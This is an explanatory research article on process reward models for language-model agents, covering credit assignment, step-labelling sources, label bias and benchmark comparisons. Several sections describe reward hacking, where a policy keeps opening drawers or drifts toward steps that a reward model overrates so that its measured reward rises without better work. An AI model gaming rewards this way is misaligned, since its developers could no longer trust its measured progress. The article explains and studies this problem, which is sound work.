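# Reward hacking and biased annotation in process supervision of language-model agents

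## Process supervision of agents and how it fails

Process supervision trains language models by rewarding the individual steps of a task, rather than only the finished result. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in its earliest form people checked a model's reasoning step by step, chiefly in mathematics. Researchers have since applied the idea to agents, which are language models that act over many turns through tools or an environment and see the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent might browse the web, edit a code base or move around a simulated house. The scores for its steps come from people, automatic estimates or other language models, and all of these sources produce errors. Training can make the agent reproduce those errors, and can also push it toward whatever behaviour they happen to reward.

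### One household task

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) gives the example instruction "heat mug and put it in cabinet". It comes from a text game of household chores that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues presented in *ALFWorld* (2020). The agent types commands such as "go to shelf 1", and the game returns a line of text after each one. To finish the task, the agent has to find a mug, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the mug, find the cabinet and put the mug inside. Finding the mug often takes the longest because it may be in a closed drawer or cupboard.

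A step is one turn of this game, made up of the agent's reasoning and the command it issues. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including all the reasoning, commands and replies. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step, based on everything that has happened so far. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. It is 1 if the hot mug ends up in the cabinet and 0 if it doesn't. A process reward scores a single step, such as picking up the mug.

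Nobody can label every step of every attempt by hand during training, so developers usually collect a set of labelled steps and train a process reward model (PRM) to predict the labels of new ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the PRM's score as a function of the problem, the steps so far and the step being scored, so the score doesn't depend on anything that happens later. A person who labels a finished trajectory, by contrast, can usually see the outcome.

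Process supervision is harder for agents than for mathematics. A line of algebra has no effect on the world, and the next state of a proof is just the proof with one more line. An agent's environment reacts to its actions, and Choudhury stresses that the agent often can't know in advance how. Some actions also can't be undone. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of sending an email in error and deleting an essential file.

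### How a reward changes the policy

An outcome reward is hard to dispute. If an agent's task is to put a mug in a cabinet, a few lines of code can check whether the mug is there. The problem is how training uses that single number.

A language model writes in tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. The training algorithm compares this reward with a baseline, the expected reward, and makes the tokens of better-than-expected attempts more probable and those of worse-than-expected attempts less probable. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the baseline, often rescaled.

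Older methods train a second large model just to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

advantage of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose the agent tries the mug task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. GRPO assigns each attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt. It also clips the update, so that moving a token's probability very far in one round of training brings no extra gain. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal about what to change.

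### The credit-assignment problem

In one of the two successes among those eight attempts, the agent opened the same empty drawer twice before it found the mug. Both openings receive +1.73, the same as heating the mug. In one of the failures, the agent found the mug, heated it and ran out of turns on the way to the cabinet. Finding and heating the mug each receive −0.58. Working out which steps deserve praise or blame for a result is called credit assignment, and a single final reward hardly addresses it.

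Useless steps turn up in failures as well as successes, so over enough attempts their credit tends to cancel. But the number of attempts needed grows with the length of the task. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that an episode of the household game can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts agent runs in general at 10 to 100 turns or more. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a yes-or-no reward, the signal about any one action is roughly a hundred times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn problem. That figure is a rule of thumb from a variance argument, and I wouldn't rely on it.

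The direction of the effect is much safer than its size.

GRPO's baseline is also a problem. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that GRPO compares every step with the average result from the start of the task, even though the chance of success changes along the way. Once the agent is at the open cabinet with a hot mug in its hand, success is nearly certain, yet the last command is still credited with the full +1.73.

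One answer is to derive finer-grained credit from the final rewards. Feng and colleagues find states that several attempts passed through, such as standing in front of the same closed drawer, and compare what followed from the different actions taken there. This needs no step labels, but the comparison is noisy because what followed also depends on later actions, the environment and the length of the trajectory. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out to correct for this in *AdaStep*.

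Process supervision scores the individual steps of an attempt directly. In the process-supervision version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step onward. This can give credit to useful steps in failed attempts and withhold it from pointless steps in successful ones. But a person or an automated system has to produce the step scores, which adds a new source of error. Liu and colleagues consider the case for process reward models (PRMs) clearer when they select among candidate answers than when they supply rewards for training, where noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking. Reward hacking is a rise in the measured reward without better work on the intended task.

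### The charge for drifting

Many training recipes include a brake called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The algorithm keeps an earlier copy of the policy as a reference. For each token that the new policy writes, it compares the two probabilities. If the reference gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the new policy gives it 0.6, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm about 0.69. The average of these logarithms over the new policy's own output is the divergence, and it is zero when the two policies agree everywhere. Training then maximises

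average reward − β × divergence from the reference policy

where β sets the price of drifting. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

Choudhury uses the policy from the previous round of training as the reference because the PRM learned from steps that policy took. The PRM's scores become less trustworthy as the new policy strays from those steps. A KL penalty slows the straying but doesn't correct wrong scores, so the policy still moves toward a wrongly scored step when the added reward outweighs the penalty. GRPO doesn't always include this penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops it for simplicity and to save memory, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), where a rule-based check of the answer supplies the reward, also omits it.

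### An empty drawer

Suppose an agent in a game is looking for a mug. It opens drawer 1, and the game replies that the drawer is empty. Process supervision requires judging whether that was a good step, even though the agent has not found the mug yet.

The answer depends on what a step label is for. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels that record whether a step is correct in itself from labels that record its expected contribution to the final result. The two kinds of label differ in the case of the empty drawer.

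An annotator following Fan and colleagues' rules labels a step +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect on progress, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. The natural choice here is 0. Fan and colleagues introduced the neutral label so that agents would not lose reward for necessary searching, and the similar scheme in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) lists "sensible exploration" under 0. But Fan and colleagues also allow +1 for information that meaningfully reduces uncertainty, and the agent now knows one place where the mug isn't, so a careful annotator could defend either label. If the agent opens the same drawer again for no new reason, the label should be −1, because the rules count a repeated failed action as an error. Under a scheme with only "right" and "wrong", the annotator would have to choose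 one of those labels even for the first search.

A rollout label is the share of successes when the agent continues from that step many times, so it doesn't measure whether the search was sensible. Suppose the kitchen has six closed containers, the mug is equally likely to be in any of them, the agent has time to open three, and it always finishes the task once it has the mug. Before the first opening, its chance of success is 3 in 6, or 50%. After it opens the empty drawer, it has two openings left for five containers, so the chance falls to 2 in 5, or 40%. The step looks harmful when measured by the change in the chance of success, but the same decision would have raised that chance to 100% if the mug had been in the drawer.

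Opening the drawer leaves the average success rate across all six hiding places at 50%, since the rate is 100% in one case and 40% in the other five. But rollouts that restart one particular game keep the mug in the same place, so the drawer is empty every time and the estimate falls to 40%. The label then penalizes the agent for not knowing something it had no way to know. A cruder rule, which counts a step as good if any continuation succeeds, would give the step a positive label at the same 40% success rate.

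An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade the step, works from the transcript. It may give +1 because the agent sensibly explained that mugs are sometimes in drawers, or −1 because the step found nothing and brought the task no nearer to completion. The grade can depend on the wording of the prompt, whether the prompt offers a neutral grade, and how persuasively the agent phrased its reasoning, though none of these affects what was in the drawer. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a judge also brings its own blind spots and linguistic biases into the reward.

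So three labellers can give three different labels without any of them making a mistake, and a closer reading of the transcript can't always settle the disagreement. Zhang constructs a small case in which a hidden coin toss determines the agent's action and the recorded reward is 1 either way. The record never shows what the other action would have earned, so it is consistent both with the action having helped on average and with it having hurt. Zhang therefore treats the scores of PRMs and judges as proxies for credit until someone has checked them against a suitable target, such as a rerun from the same state with a different action.

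### Biased labels and exploited scores

Suppose that the annotators, of whatever kind, give −1 to every step that opens an empty drawer. These labels are wrong before any training begins. A PRM that learns from them gives low scores to searching, and a policy that learns from the PRM searches less, perhaps until it stops finding mugs. The policy is following the training signal as intended, not exploiting a loophole, but the signal is wrong because the labels are biased, meaning that they err in the same direction on the same kind of step. Random errors partly cancel over a large dataset, but adding more labels from a biased source repeats the bias. One can detect the bias without training anything by having careful people relabel a sample and comparing the results.

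Suppose instead that every newly opened drawer earns +1. This does little harm on the trajectories the annotators saw, where agents opened drawers to look for the mug and those that searched properly tended to finish. But training changes which trajectories occur. A policy that keeps opening drawers after picking up the mug collects more reward than one that walks straight to the microwave, so training makes drawer-opening more probable. In an exploited score like this one, the error may have been small or rare at the start, but optimisation moves the policy towards trajectories where it is large.

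Wang, Tian and colleagues describe reward hacking in terms of a proxy gap, the true value of an output minus its measured reward. Reward hacking occurs when training systematically shifts probability toward outputs whose measured reward is high while their true value falls. Their survey connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high score usually accompanies good work. Strong optimisation then moves the policy toward kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score may reflect surface features instead.

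A policy can exploit a PRM's scores even when every label is correct. The PRM still has to estimate scores for unlabelled steps, some of those estimates will be too high, and training reinforces the overrated steps. Choudhury says this happens when the policy drifts too far from the steps on which the PRM was trained, or when the PRM was trained on too few rollouts to generalise well. Biased labels can also spoil a policy without any exploitation, as with the agent that stops searching.

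Annotation bias is visible on a fixed set of trajectories and stays the same throughout training. Reward hacking tends to develop as training goes on, with the process reward still rising while task success stalls or drops. Annotation bias can also lead to reward hacking, because when a labeller is too generous to one kind of step, a policy can gain reward by taking more of those steps without getting better at the task.

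Developers have tried three kinds of remedy. With ensembles, they train several reward models and combine or compare their scores, hoping that the models won't all overrate the same step. Outcome anchoring uses the final result to limit, gate or rescale the process reward, so an agent earns little or nothing for opening drawers if the mug never reaches the cabinet. Per-step filtering removes, zeroes or penalises individual steps or step labels that fail a check. For example, a step might fail because the agent looks again in a drawer it has already found empty.

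## Step labels from people, rollouts and language models

Labellers can disagree about whether an agent should have searched a drawer that turned out to be empty, because the answer depends on what the agent could have known. Mathematics mostly avoids this problem. A line of algebra is right or wrong whatever the solver writes next, so researchers can measure how often an annotator errs. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares step labels from people, rollouts and an LLM judge. The team trained PRMs on each set of labels and gave them all the same two tests. Agent trajectories raise further problems for labellers, but each annotator's basic errors are easiest to see in mathematics.

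### How people labelled PRM800K

The human labels are the oldest of the three sets. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected them at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step* and published them as PRM800K, which holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step to a line, and people labelled the steps in order. They marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a valid but poor suggestion. Users of the data could later decide whether to count neutral steps as right or wrong.

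One solution in the data set is to the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. Its first two steps only state a plan, and the labeller rated both neutral. The third step has a negative label because it gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000. The remaining steps have no labels because the labeller stopped at the first error. Stopping there reduces the cost of labelling and simplifies the comparison with outcome labels. Both methods give the same information about a correct solution, but for a wrong one the step labels also show where the first mistake is.

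Lightman and colleagues preferred to have people label "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly although the final answer was wrong, and they retrained the PRM as labels came in. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM replacing the human labellers, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. The final PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the held-out test problems. However, Lightman and colleagues used it only to choose among completed solutions and trained no policy against it, so their result doesn't show how reliable the labels would be under optimisation.

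Human labellers also make errors. The OpenAI researchers screened labellers with 30 questions and later compared their labels with gold labels, but only for some of the solutions. The written instructions could also introduce a bias. They said that a good step should take no more than about 30 seconds to verify, and told labellers to mark a step bad if they needed pencil and paper to check it. Labellers who follow these instructions can therefore reject a correct step because it is laborious to check. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs to subjects beyond mathematics, has almost the same clause in its labelling criteria. Training a policy on such labels would encourage short, easily checked steps, which may well be desirable but aren't necessarily correct.

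### One success in eight

For the rollout labels, Zhang and colleagues used 860,000 solutions that Qwen models had written to problems with known answers. Starting from each step, another Qwen model finished the solution eight times. The step counted as correct if at least one of the eight attempts reached the known answer. Otherwise it counted as wrong, and the researchers dropped all the steps after it.

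If the model recovers from a wrong step in 10% of its attempts, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so the wrong step gets a positive label about 57% of the time. If the model reaches the answer from a correct step in a hard problem in only 20% of its attempts, all eight fail with probability 0.8⁸, so the correct step gets a negative label about 17% of the time.

Using more rollouts makes the correct step less likely to fail but the wrong step more likely to pass. With sixteen attempts, the correct step fails only 3% of the time, but the wrong one passes 81% of the time. Requiring two successes out of eight has the opposite effect, with the wrong step passing 19% of the time and the correct one failing half the time. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on three million samples, and results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend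 the one-success rule to anyone who has to rely on rollouts alone.

A rollout label also depends on the model that finishes the solutions. If a weak model reaches the right answer from a correct step only 5% of the time, the step will be mislabeled as incorrect in 66% of cases. If a strong model recovers from a mistake half the time, an incorrect step will be labeled correct 99.6% of the time. Switching to a better model can therefore make the labels worse at catching mistakes.

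A very lenient labelling rule can also make a data set look cleaner than it is. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 565,000 solutions to problems with images, counting a step as correct if any of sixteen continuations succeeded. Only 3.57% of the 3.17 million steps received negative labels. Many of the steps with the lowest success rates were still labelled positive because a few continuations succeeded by luck, and Li and colleagues argue that these labels act like labels with the sign reversed. Training worked better on solutions that mixed right and wrong steps and whose positive steps had high success rates. With one base model, training on a tenth of the data, chosen this way, matched training on the full set.

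Some developers use a relative rule instead. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a threshold to a step's relative progress. For the first step, or after a prefix with no successes, it uses a fixed 50% success rate. When people checked 450 labels in a separate evaluation set, they corrected 46, about 10%. Because they started from the existing labels, they may have let borderline ones stand, so independent labelling could reveal more disagreement.

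### Asking a language model

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as an LLM judge to check each step of the same 860,000 solutions. Such a judge doesn't need to finish the problem and can catch an error even if later steps recover from it, but it has to recognise the error by reading.

The reliability of a language model's step labels seems to depend on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for question answering with document search, using labels from the language model QwQ-32B. Human reviewers of 50 trajectories agreed with 84% of its labels. A separate audit compared the labels with a frontier model's and measured agreement for each step type using kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The last figure is rough because reasoning steps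 made up only a tenth of the audit. Still, an overall agreement rate of 84% can hide very low agreement on one type of step.

### The reversal

Zhang and colleagues first tested PRMs with best-of-8. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each problem, the PRM multiplied its step scores to score each solution, and the researchers checked whether the top-scored solution had the right final answer. The second test was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error, if there was one. A PRM has to identify that step or report that there is no error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a PRM that accepts every solution scores zero.

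| Source of the labels | Training samples | Best-of-8, average % correct | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd, an older public data set) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Majority vote, no PRM | – | 66.2 | – |

The three main sets ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. The rollout labels did best at choosing among eight answers and worst at locating errors, and the human labels did the opposite.

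The best-of-8 half of this result is weak, because the rollout labels lead the human ones by a single point, and more than two thirds of that point comes from Minerva Math, one of the seven problem sets. Taking the most common of the eight answers, without a PRM, beat all of the PRMs. Lightman and colleagues had earlier beaten majority voting with a PRM trained on human labels, but they built theirs on GPT-4 and tested it with far more candidates. So the type of label alone doesn't determine whether a PRM beats majority voting.

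The gap on ProcessBench is much larger, and it widens as the problems get harder. The sets below run from school arithmetic on the left to olympiad-level problems on the right.

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| LLM judge (Qwen data) | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
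| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The PRM trained on Qwen rollout labels performs best on GSM8K. On Omni-MATH, however, it accepts only 54% of fully correct solutions, compared with 86% for the PRM trained on human labels and 95% for the one trained on the judge's labels. This is what one would expect if the rollout model often failed to finish hard problems from correct steps, so that those steps were labeled negative.

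Best-of-8 evaluation hides much of a process reward model's (PRM's) weakness at finding wrong steps because it checks only the final answer. Models often reach a correct answer through a wrong step, and do so more often on harder problems. A PRM that correctly gives such a step a low score may therefore do worse on best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer and a flawed step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the error in an average of 3.8% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

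The way step scores are combined has to match the labels. If a PRM estimates the chance that each step is correct, multiplying the estimates gives a rough chance that the whole solution is correct. Rollout scores estimate the chance of eventual success, so each one already reflects the earlier steps. If the chance of success is 50% after each of four steps, multiplying the scores gives about 6%, though the chance of success is still 50%. Zhang and colleagues got better results from the last score alone for PRMs trained on rollout labels, and from the product or the minimum for those trained on human or judge labels.

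The comparison between rollouts and the language-model judge is fairly clean because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels cover different problems and solutions by a different model, and there are less than a third as many of them. They still gave the best results at locating errors, which is impressive, but part of this advantage may come from shared conventions about what counts as an error, since ProcessBench's reference labels also come from people.

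*LeanPRM* (2026) suggests that labeling conventions matter. It translates each step of a proof into Lean, a formal language that software can check, and marks the first step without a justification. ProcessBench accepts an unjustified step as long as the solution remains valid. At three successive checkpoints of one training run, the number of flags that came before ProcessBench's marked step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference in conventions, but acknowledges that the explanation is untested. The formal check also rejects some correct steps. In one example, a step uses a true fact about divisibility but gets a negative label because the Lean version names the theorem in a form that the software doesn't accept.

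### Correcting rollout labels

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors in rollout labels by running rollouts with four models on the ProcessBench solutions and comparing where the rollouts and people placed the first error. When the rollouts placed it too early, the problem was usually one the model seldom solved, so it failed even from correct steps. When they placed it too late, the model had repaired an early mistake and still reached the answer. These late placements clustered on problems the model usually solved for the stronger Qwen model, but were spread more evenly for Llama.

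Ding and colleagues correct for both errors using the model's success rate on the whole problem, which they call self-confidence. They keep only problems where this rate is high, accept solutions with right answers without further checks, and run rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. They also soften the labels of steps up to two places before the apparent first error. Each of these labels is the model's success rate from that step divided by its self-confidence, capped at 1. If the model succeeds from a step 30% of the time and solves the whole problem 60% of the time, the label is 0.5.

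The resulting PRM scored 56.8 on ProcessBench when trained on 101,000 samples labelled by a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, about the same as the 56.5 for the human-labelled PRM800K. It reached 59.1 with 197,000 samples from three models. The paper's headline improvement, from 19.9 to 59.1, overstates the effect of the correction because the baseline is an untrained model prompted as a judge. The lead over human labels comes from the easier problems. On OlympiadBench, the larger version scores 45.9 against 50.7 for PRM800K and accepts only 48% of the fully correct solutions, so the correction apparently leaves considerable underestimation on hard problems.

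*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on rollout labels that overrate a wrong step because the model later corrects the error. In one example, the problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101, and the solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. The same PRM gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3.

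The first correction uses a judge for a narrower task than labelling every step. The judge reads each successful rollout and looks for a later step that explicitly revises or rejects the step under review. If it finds one, that rollout counts as a failure for the step. Measured against human labels from PRM800K, the correction raised the F1 score from 0.521 to 0.685 and accuracy from 61% to 68% on one set of solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Across all the models tested, accuracy after correction was between about 67% and 71%, so roughly three in ten labels still disagreed with the human label.

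In a second stage, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the corrected labels, use it to rescore the training data, and replace any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a set tolerance. They repeat this, lowering the tolerance each time. On ProcessBench, the average F1 rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 after the judge's correction and 57.4 after the repeated relabelling. The relabelling added almost as much as the judge's correction without new outside information, but the PRM can also overwrite a correct label with its own mistake. Results on the human-labelled test solutions suggest that relabelling helped more than it hurt here. Xie and colleagues didn't use the PRM for reinforcement learning, where a policy could find and exploit its remaining mistakes.

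### Keeping only what two annotators agree on

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was a consensus filter that keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the LLM judge agree on where the first error is. It discarded about 60% of the 860,000 solutions. The PRM trained on the remainder did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. The three PRMs hardly differed on best-of-8.

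The team then applied the filter to three million samples and kept half. Their released 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 on best-of-8, finally beating majority voting. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3 and 69.3. These scores reflect both the filter and the additional data, so they don't isolate the filter's effect.

Ding and colleagues object that filtering with a large judge amounts to distilling the judge's ability into a smaller model. The objection has some merit, since the judge had ten times as many parameters as the smaller PRM. But when prompted to find errors, the same judge scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, well below the PRM it had helped to train. The rollouts probably contributed information the judge lacked, because they use the known final answers.

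The filter can only remove errors on which the annotators disagree. Suppose the rollouts and the judge each pass 30 of 100 wrong steps. If their errors are independent, both pass 9 steps, both catch 49, and the filter discards the other 42. About 16% of the remaining 58 labels are wrong, down from 30%. If both pass the same 30 steps, the filter discards nothing and 30% of the labels remain wrong.

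Rollouts and the judge probably miss some of the same errors. A false statement that does not affect the answer will pass the rollouts, and if it is well written it may pass the judge too. In the Qwen data, models from one family wrote, continued and judged the solutions, so they may have tended to miss the same errors. The filter also tends to remove the cases that annotators find difficult, which are the ones a PRM most needs to learn from.

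### Overcredit

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, tested the consensus-filtered Qwen PRM on PRMBench, another benchmark of step-level errors. It accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps but rejected only 4.3% of the correct ones. They call this overcredit bias and attribute it partly to imbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because a single wrong step makes the whole solution count as wrong. A PRM that learns to label each step separately is therefore trained mostly on positive examples, and can do fairly well by approving any step that looks plausible.

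PRM800K can't be the direct cause in the Qwen PRM, which learned from rollout and judge labels. But the way of training may matter in both cases. The correction that Agrawal and colleagues propose, PRISM, trains on pairs. The PRM sees a correct and an incorrect next step for the same partial solution, and the loss is

−log σ(score of the correct step − score of the incorrect step)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the correct step scores well above the other, and large when the order is wrong. About 26,000 pairs came from PRM800K's existing labels. To get more, the researchers took a later step of the same solution and used it as a wrong next step, on the grounds that it came too early. This produced some 220,000 pairs without new human work. It could also teach the PRM to punish a legitimate shortcut.

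On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps that the PRM passed fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. When the researchers kept the ordinary loss and only added data, the PRM still passed 67.0% of the wrong steps, which suggests that much of the gain came from comparing steps directly.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that this trade is worth making, and offer a proof about best-of-N selection. Let p be the share of correct answers among the candidates and α the share of wrong answers that a yes-or-no scorer accepts. If the scorer never rejects a correct answer, then with very many candidates the chance of selecting a correct one approaches

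p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If half the candidate answers are correct (p = 50%) and the scorer accepts every correct answer but also 40% of wrong ones (α = 40%), the accuracy of the selected answer can't exceed about 71%, however many candidates are sampled. If the scorer instead rejects some correct answers but never accepts wrong ones, accuracy approaches 100% as candidates are added.

The proof treats each kind of error separately, but real PRMs make both. If the scorer in the example also rejects half of the correct answers, the limit drops from 71% to about 56%. Rejecting correct answers therefore does more harm than the two separate cases suggest. PRISM's trade-off still looks favourable on this count, because it reduced the errors passed by far more than it increased the correct steps rejected. When Agrawal and colleagues used each PRM as the reward for training a small policy with GRPO, the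 policy trained with PRISM scored higher on GSM8K (42.5% against 31.2%) but slightly lower on two of the harder problem sets.

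## Labelling and judging the steps of tool-using agents

Anyone who knows the mathematics can check a line of algebra by reading it, but to check an agent's step, a labeller may need to know what a database contained, what a company's refund rules allowed, or whether the chart in a saved file shows what the agent claims. Some steps also fail through no fault of the agent, such as when it follows a valid link to a page that is down. Labelling rules for agents therefore have to cover more than those for mathematics, and research groups have written them differently.

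Fan and colleagues wrote their rules for *AgentProcessBench*, which contains 8,509 human step labels on 1,000 trajectories. They drew 200 tasks, 50 from each of four existing tests. HotpotQA has questions that need several Wikipedia articles, GAIA requires research on the open web, BFCL requires tool calls over several turns, and τ²-Bench simulates customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow company rules. Five models, from a small Qwen model to GPT-5, each attempted every task.

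### One mistake, several negative labels

Each step gets +1, 0 or −1, the same labels an annotator could dispute in the empty-drawer example. A step that finds and fixes an earlier mistake also gets +1. A reasonable attempt that fails for outside reasons gets 0. A step gets −1 if it misreads tool output, invents evidence or breaks company rules.

The people who labelled PRM800K stopped at the first error. An agent carries on after a mistake, and its later steps may build on the mistake, so Fan and colleagues added an error-propagation rule. Every later step that depends on a wrong step also gets −1, until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves to a part of the task that doesn't depend on it.

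Suppose a customer tells an airline's agent that her ticket is refundable, and the agent believes her without looking up the booking. That step gets −1. The agent then calculates the refund correctly and pays it, and both of those steps also get −1 because they rest on the unchecked claim. If she next asks about baggage and the agent looks up the allowance properly, that step gets +1. Penalising the dependent steps keeps the agent from getting credit for careful arithmetic on a false premise, but it also gives a sound calculation a bad score, and a PRM has to trace that score to an error several steps earlier.

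Fan and colleagues tested the rule on GAIA, with eight attempts at each task. A judge kept the attempts it considered successful and chose among them by their step labels. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode as the judge, the chosen attempt was right 64.2% of the time with the rule and 50.9% without it. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview also did better with the rule (58.5% against 52.8%), but DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking did worse (49.1% against 52.8%). Fan and colleagues conclude that the rule helps judges that can reliably trace an error through later steps. That is plausible, but the percentages all fit a set of 53 tasks, so the differences range from two to seven tasks.

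The rule also complicates comparisons between agents. The small Qwen model solved the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks and so had fewer later steps that could be marked wrong. A reward equal to the share of correct steps could favour an agent that quits after its first mistake.

Even with the rule, 47% of the steps in the failed customer-service conversations were correct. In the successful GAIA attempts, 12% of the steps were wrong. An outcome reward would penalize those correct steps and reward the wrong ones.

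### How far people agreed

Two people labelled each trajectory independently. They had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and had passed a test on the labelling rules. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. Kappa was 0.767, which implies that they would have agreed on about 53% of the steps by chance.

Annotators disagreed on the other 10.9% of steps, which is roughly 930 steps, or nearly one per trajectory. These disagreements probably cluster, since the propagation rule turns one dispute about where an error began into several disputed steps. The rule can also turn one agreement into several, so the 8,509 labels represent fewer than 8,509 separate judgements.

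The annotators could see official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, though their instructions were to verify every step themselves. Annotators who see the same suggestions may agree partly because of them, so Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 trajectories without the models' suggestions. This group matched the original labels on 84.06% of the steps.

Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. Either effect would produce the drop from 89% to 84%, so the drop alone can't show this. Their interpretation is supported by how often the annotators overruled the models, since the final labels matched each model's suggestions on only 67% to 72% of the steps. For someone training a PRM, 84% may be the more useful number, because it estimates how often other people working without those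 suggestions would give the label in the data set. A PRM that matches the labels much more often than that has probably also learned some of the original annotators' habits.

### How far models agreed with people

Fan and colleagues then gave 20 models the complete trajectories and asked them to label every step. They measured the share of steps on which a model's label matched the human label, and the share of trajectories in which the model found the same first error as the human labels or correctly reported none.

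| Judge | Steps matched, % | First error matched, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 54.4 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 35.3 | 37.5 |

Fan and colleagues' step counts imply that about 63% of all steps are labelled +1, so a judge that approved every step would match the human labels about 63% of the time. Eight of the eleven models in the open-source group scored below this baseline. The best model, at 81.6%, came close to the 84% that the second group of people reached on its sample. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

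Models with similar agreement rates can still make different kinds of error. Fan and colleagues looked closely at the strongest proprietary model and the strongest open-source one, and found that both gave +1 too often, the same overcredit bias seen in the mathematics PRMs.

Both models had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. It may become clear whether a search was useful only later, when the agent uses the results or doesn't. But under its instructions, the judge must assess each step using only what was known at the time. Because it sees the whole trajectory, it has to ignore evidence from later steps and still distinguish sensible exploration from pointless repetition.

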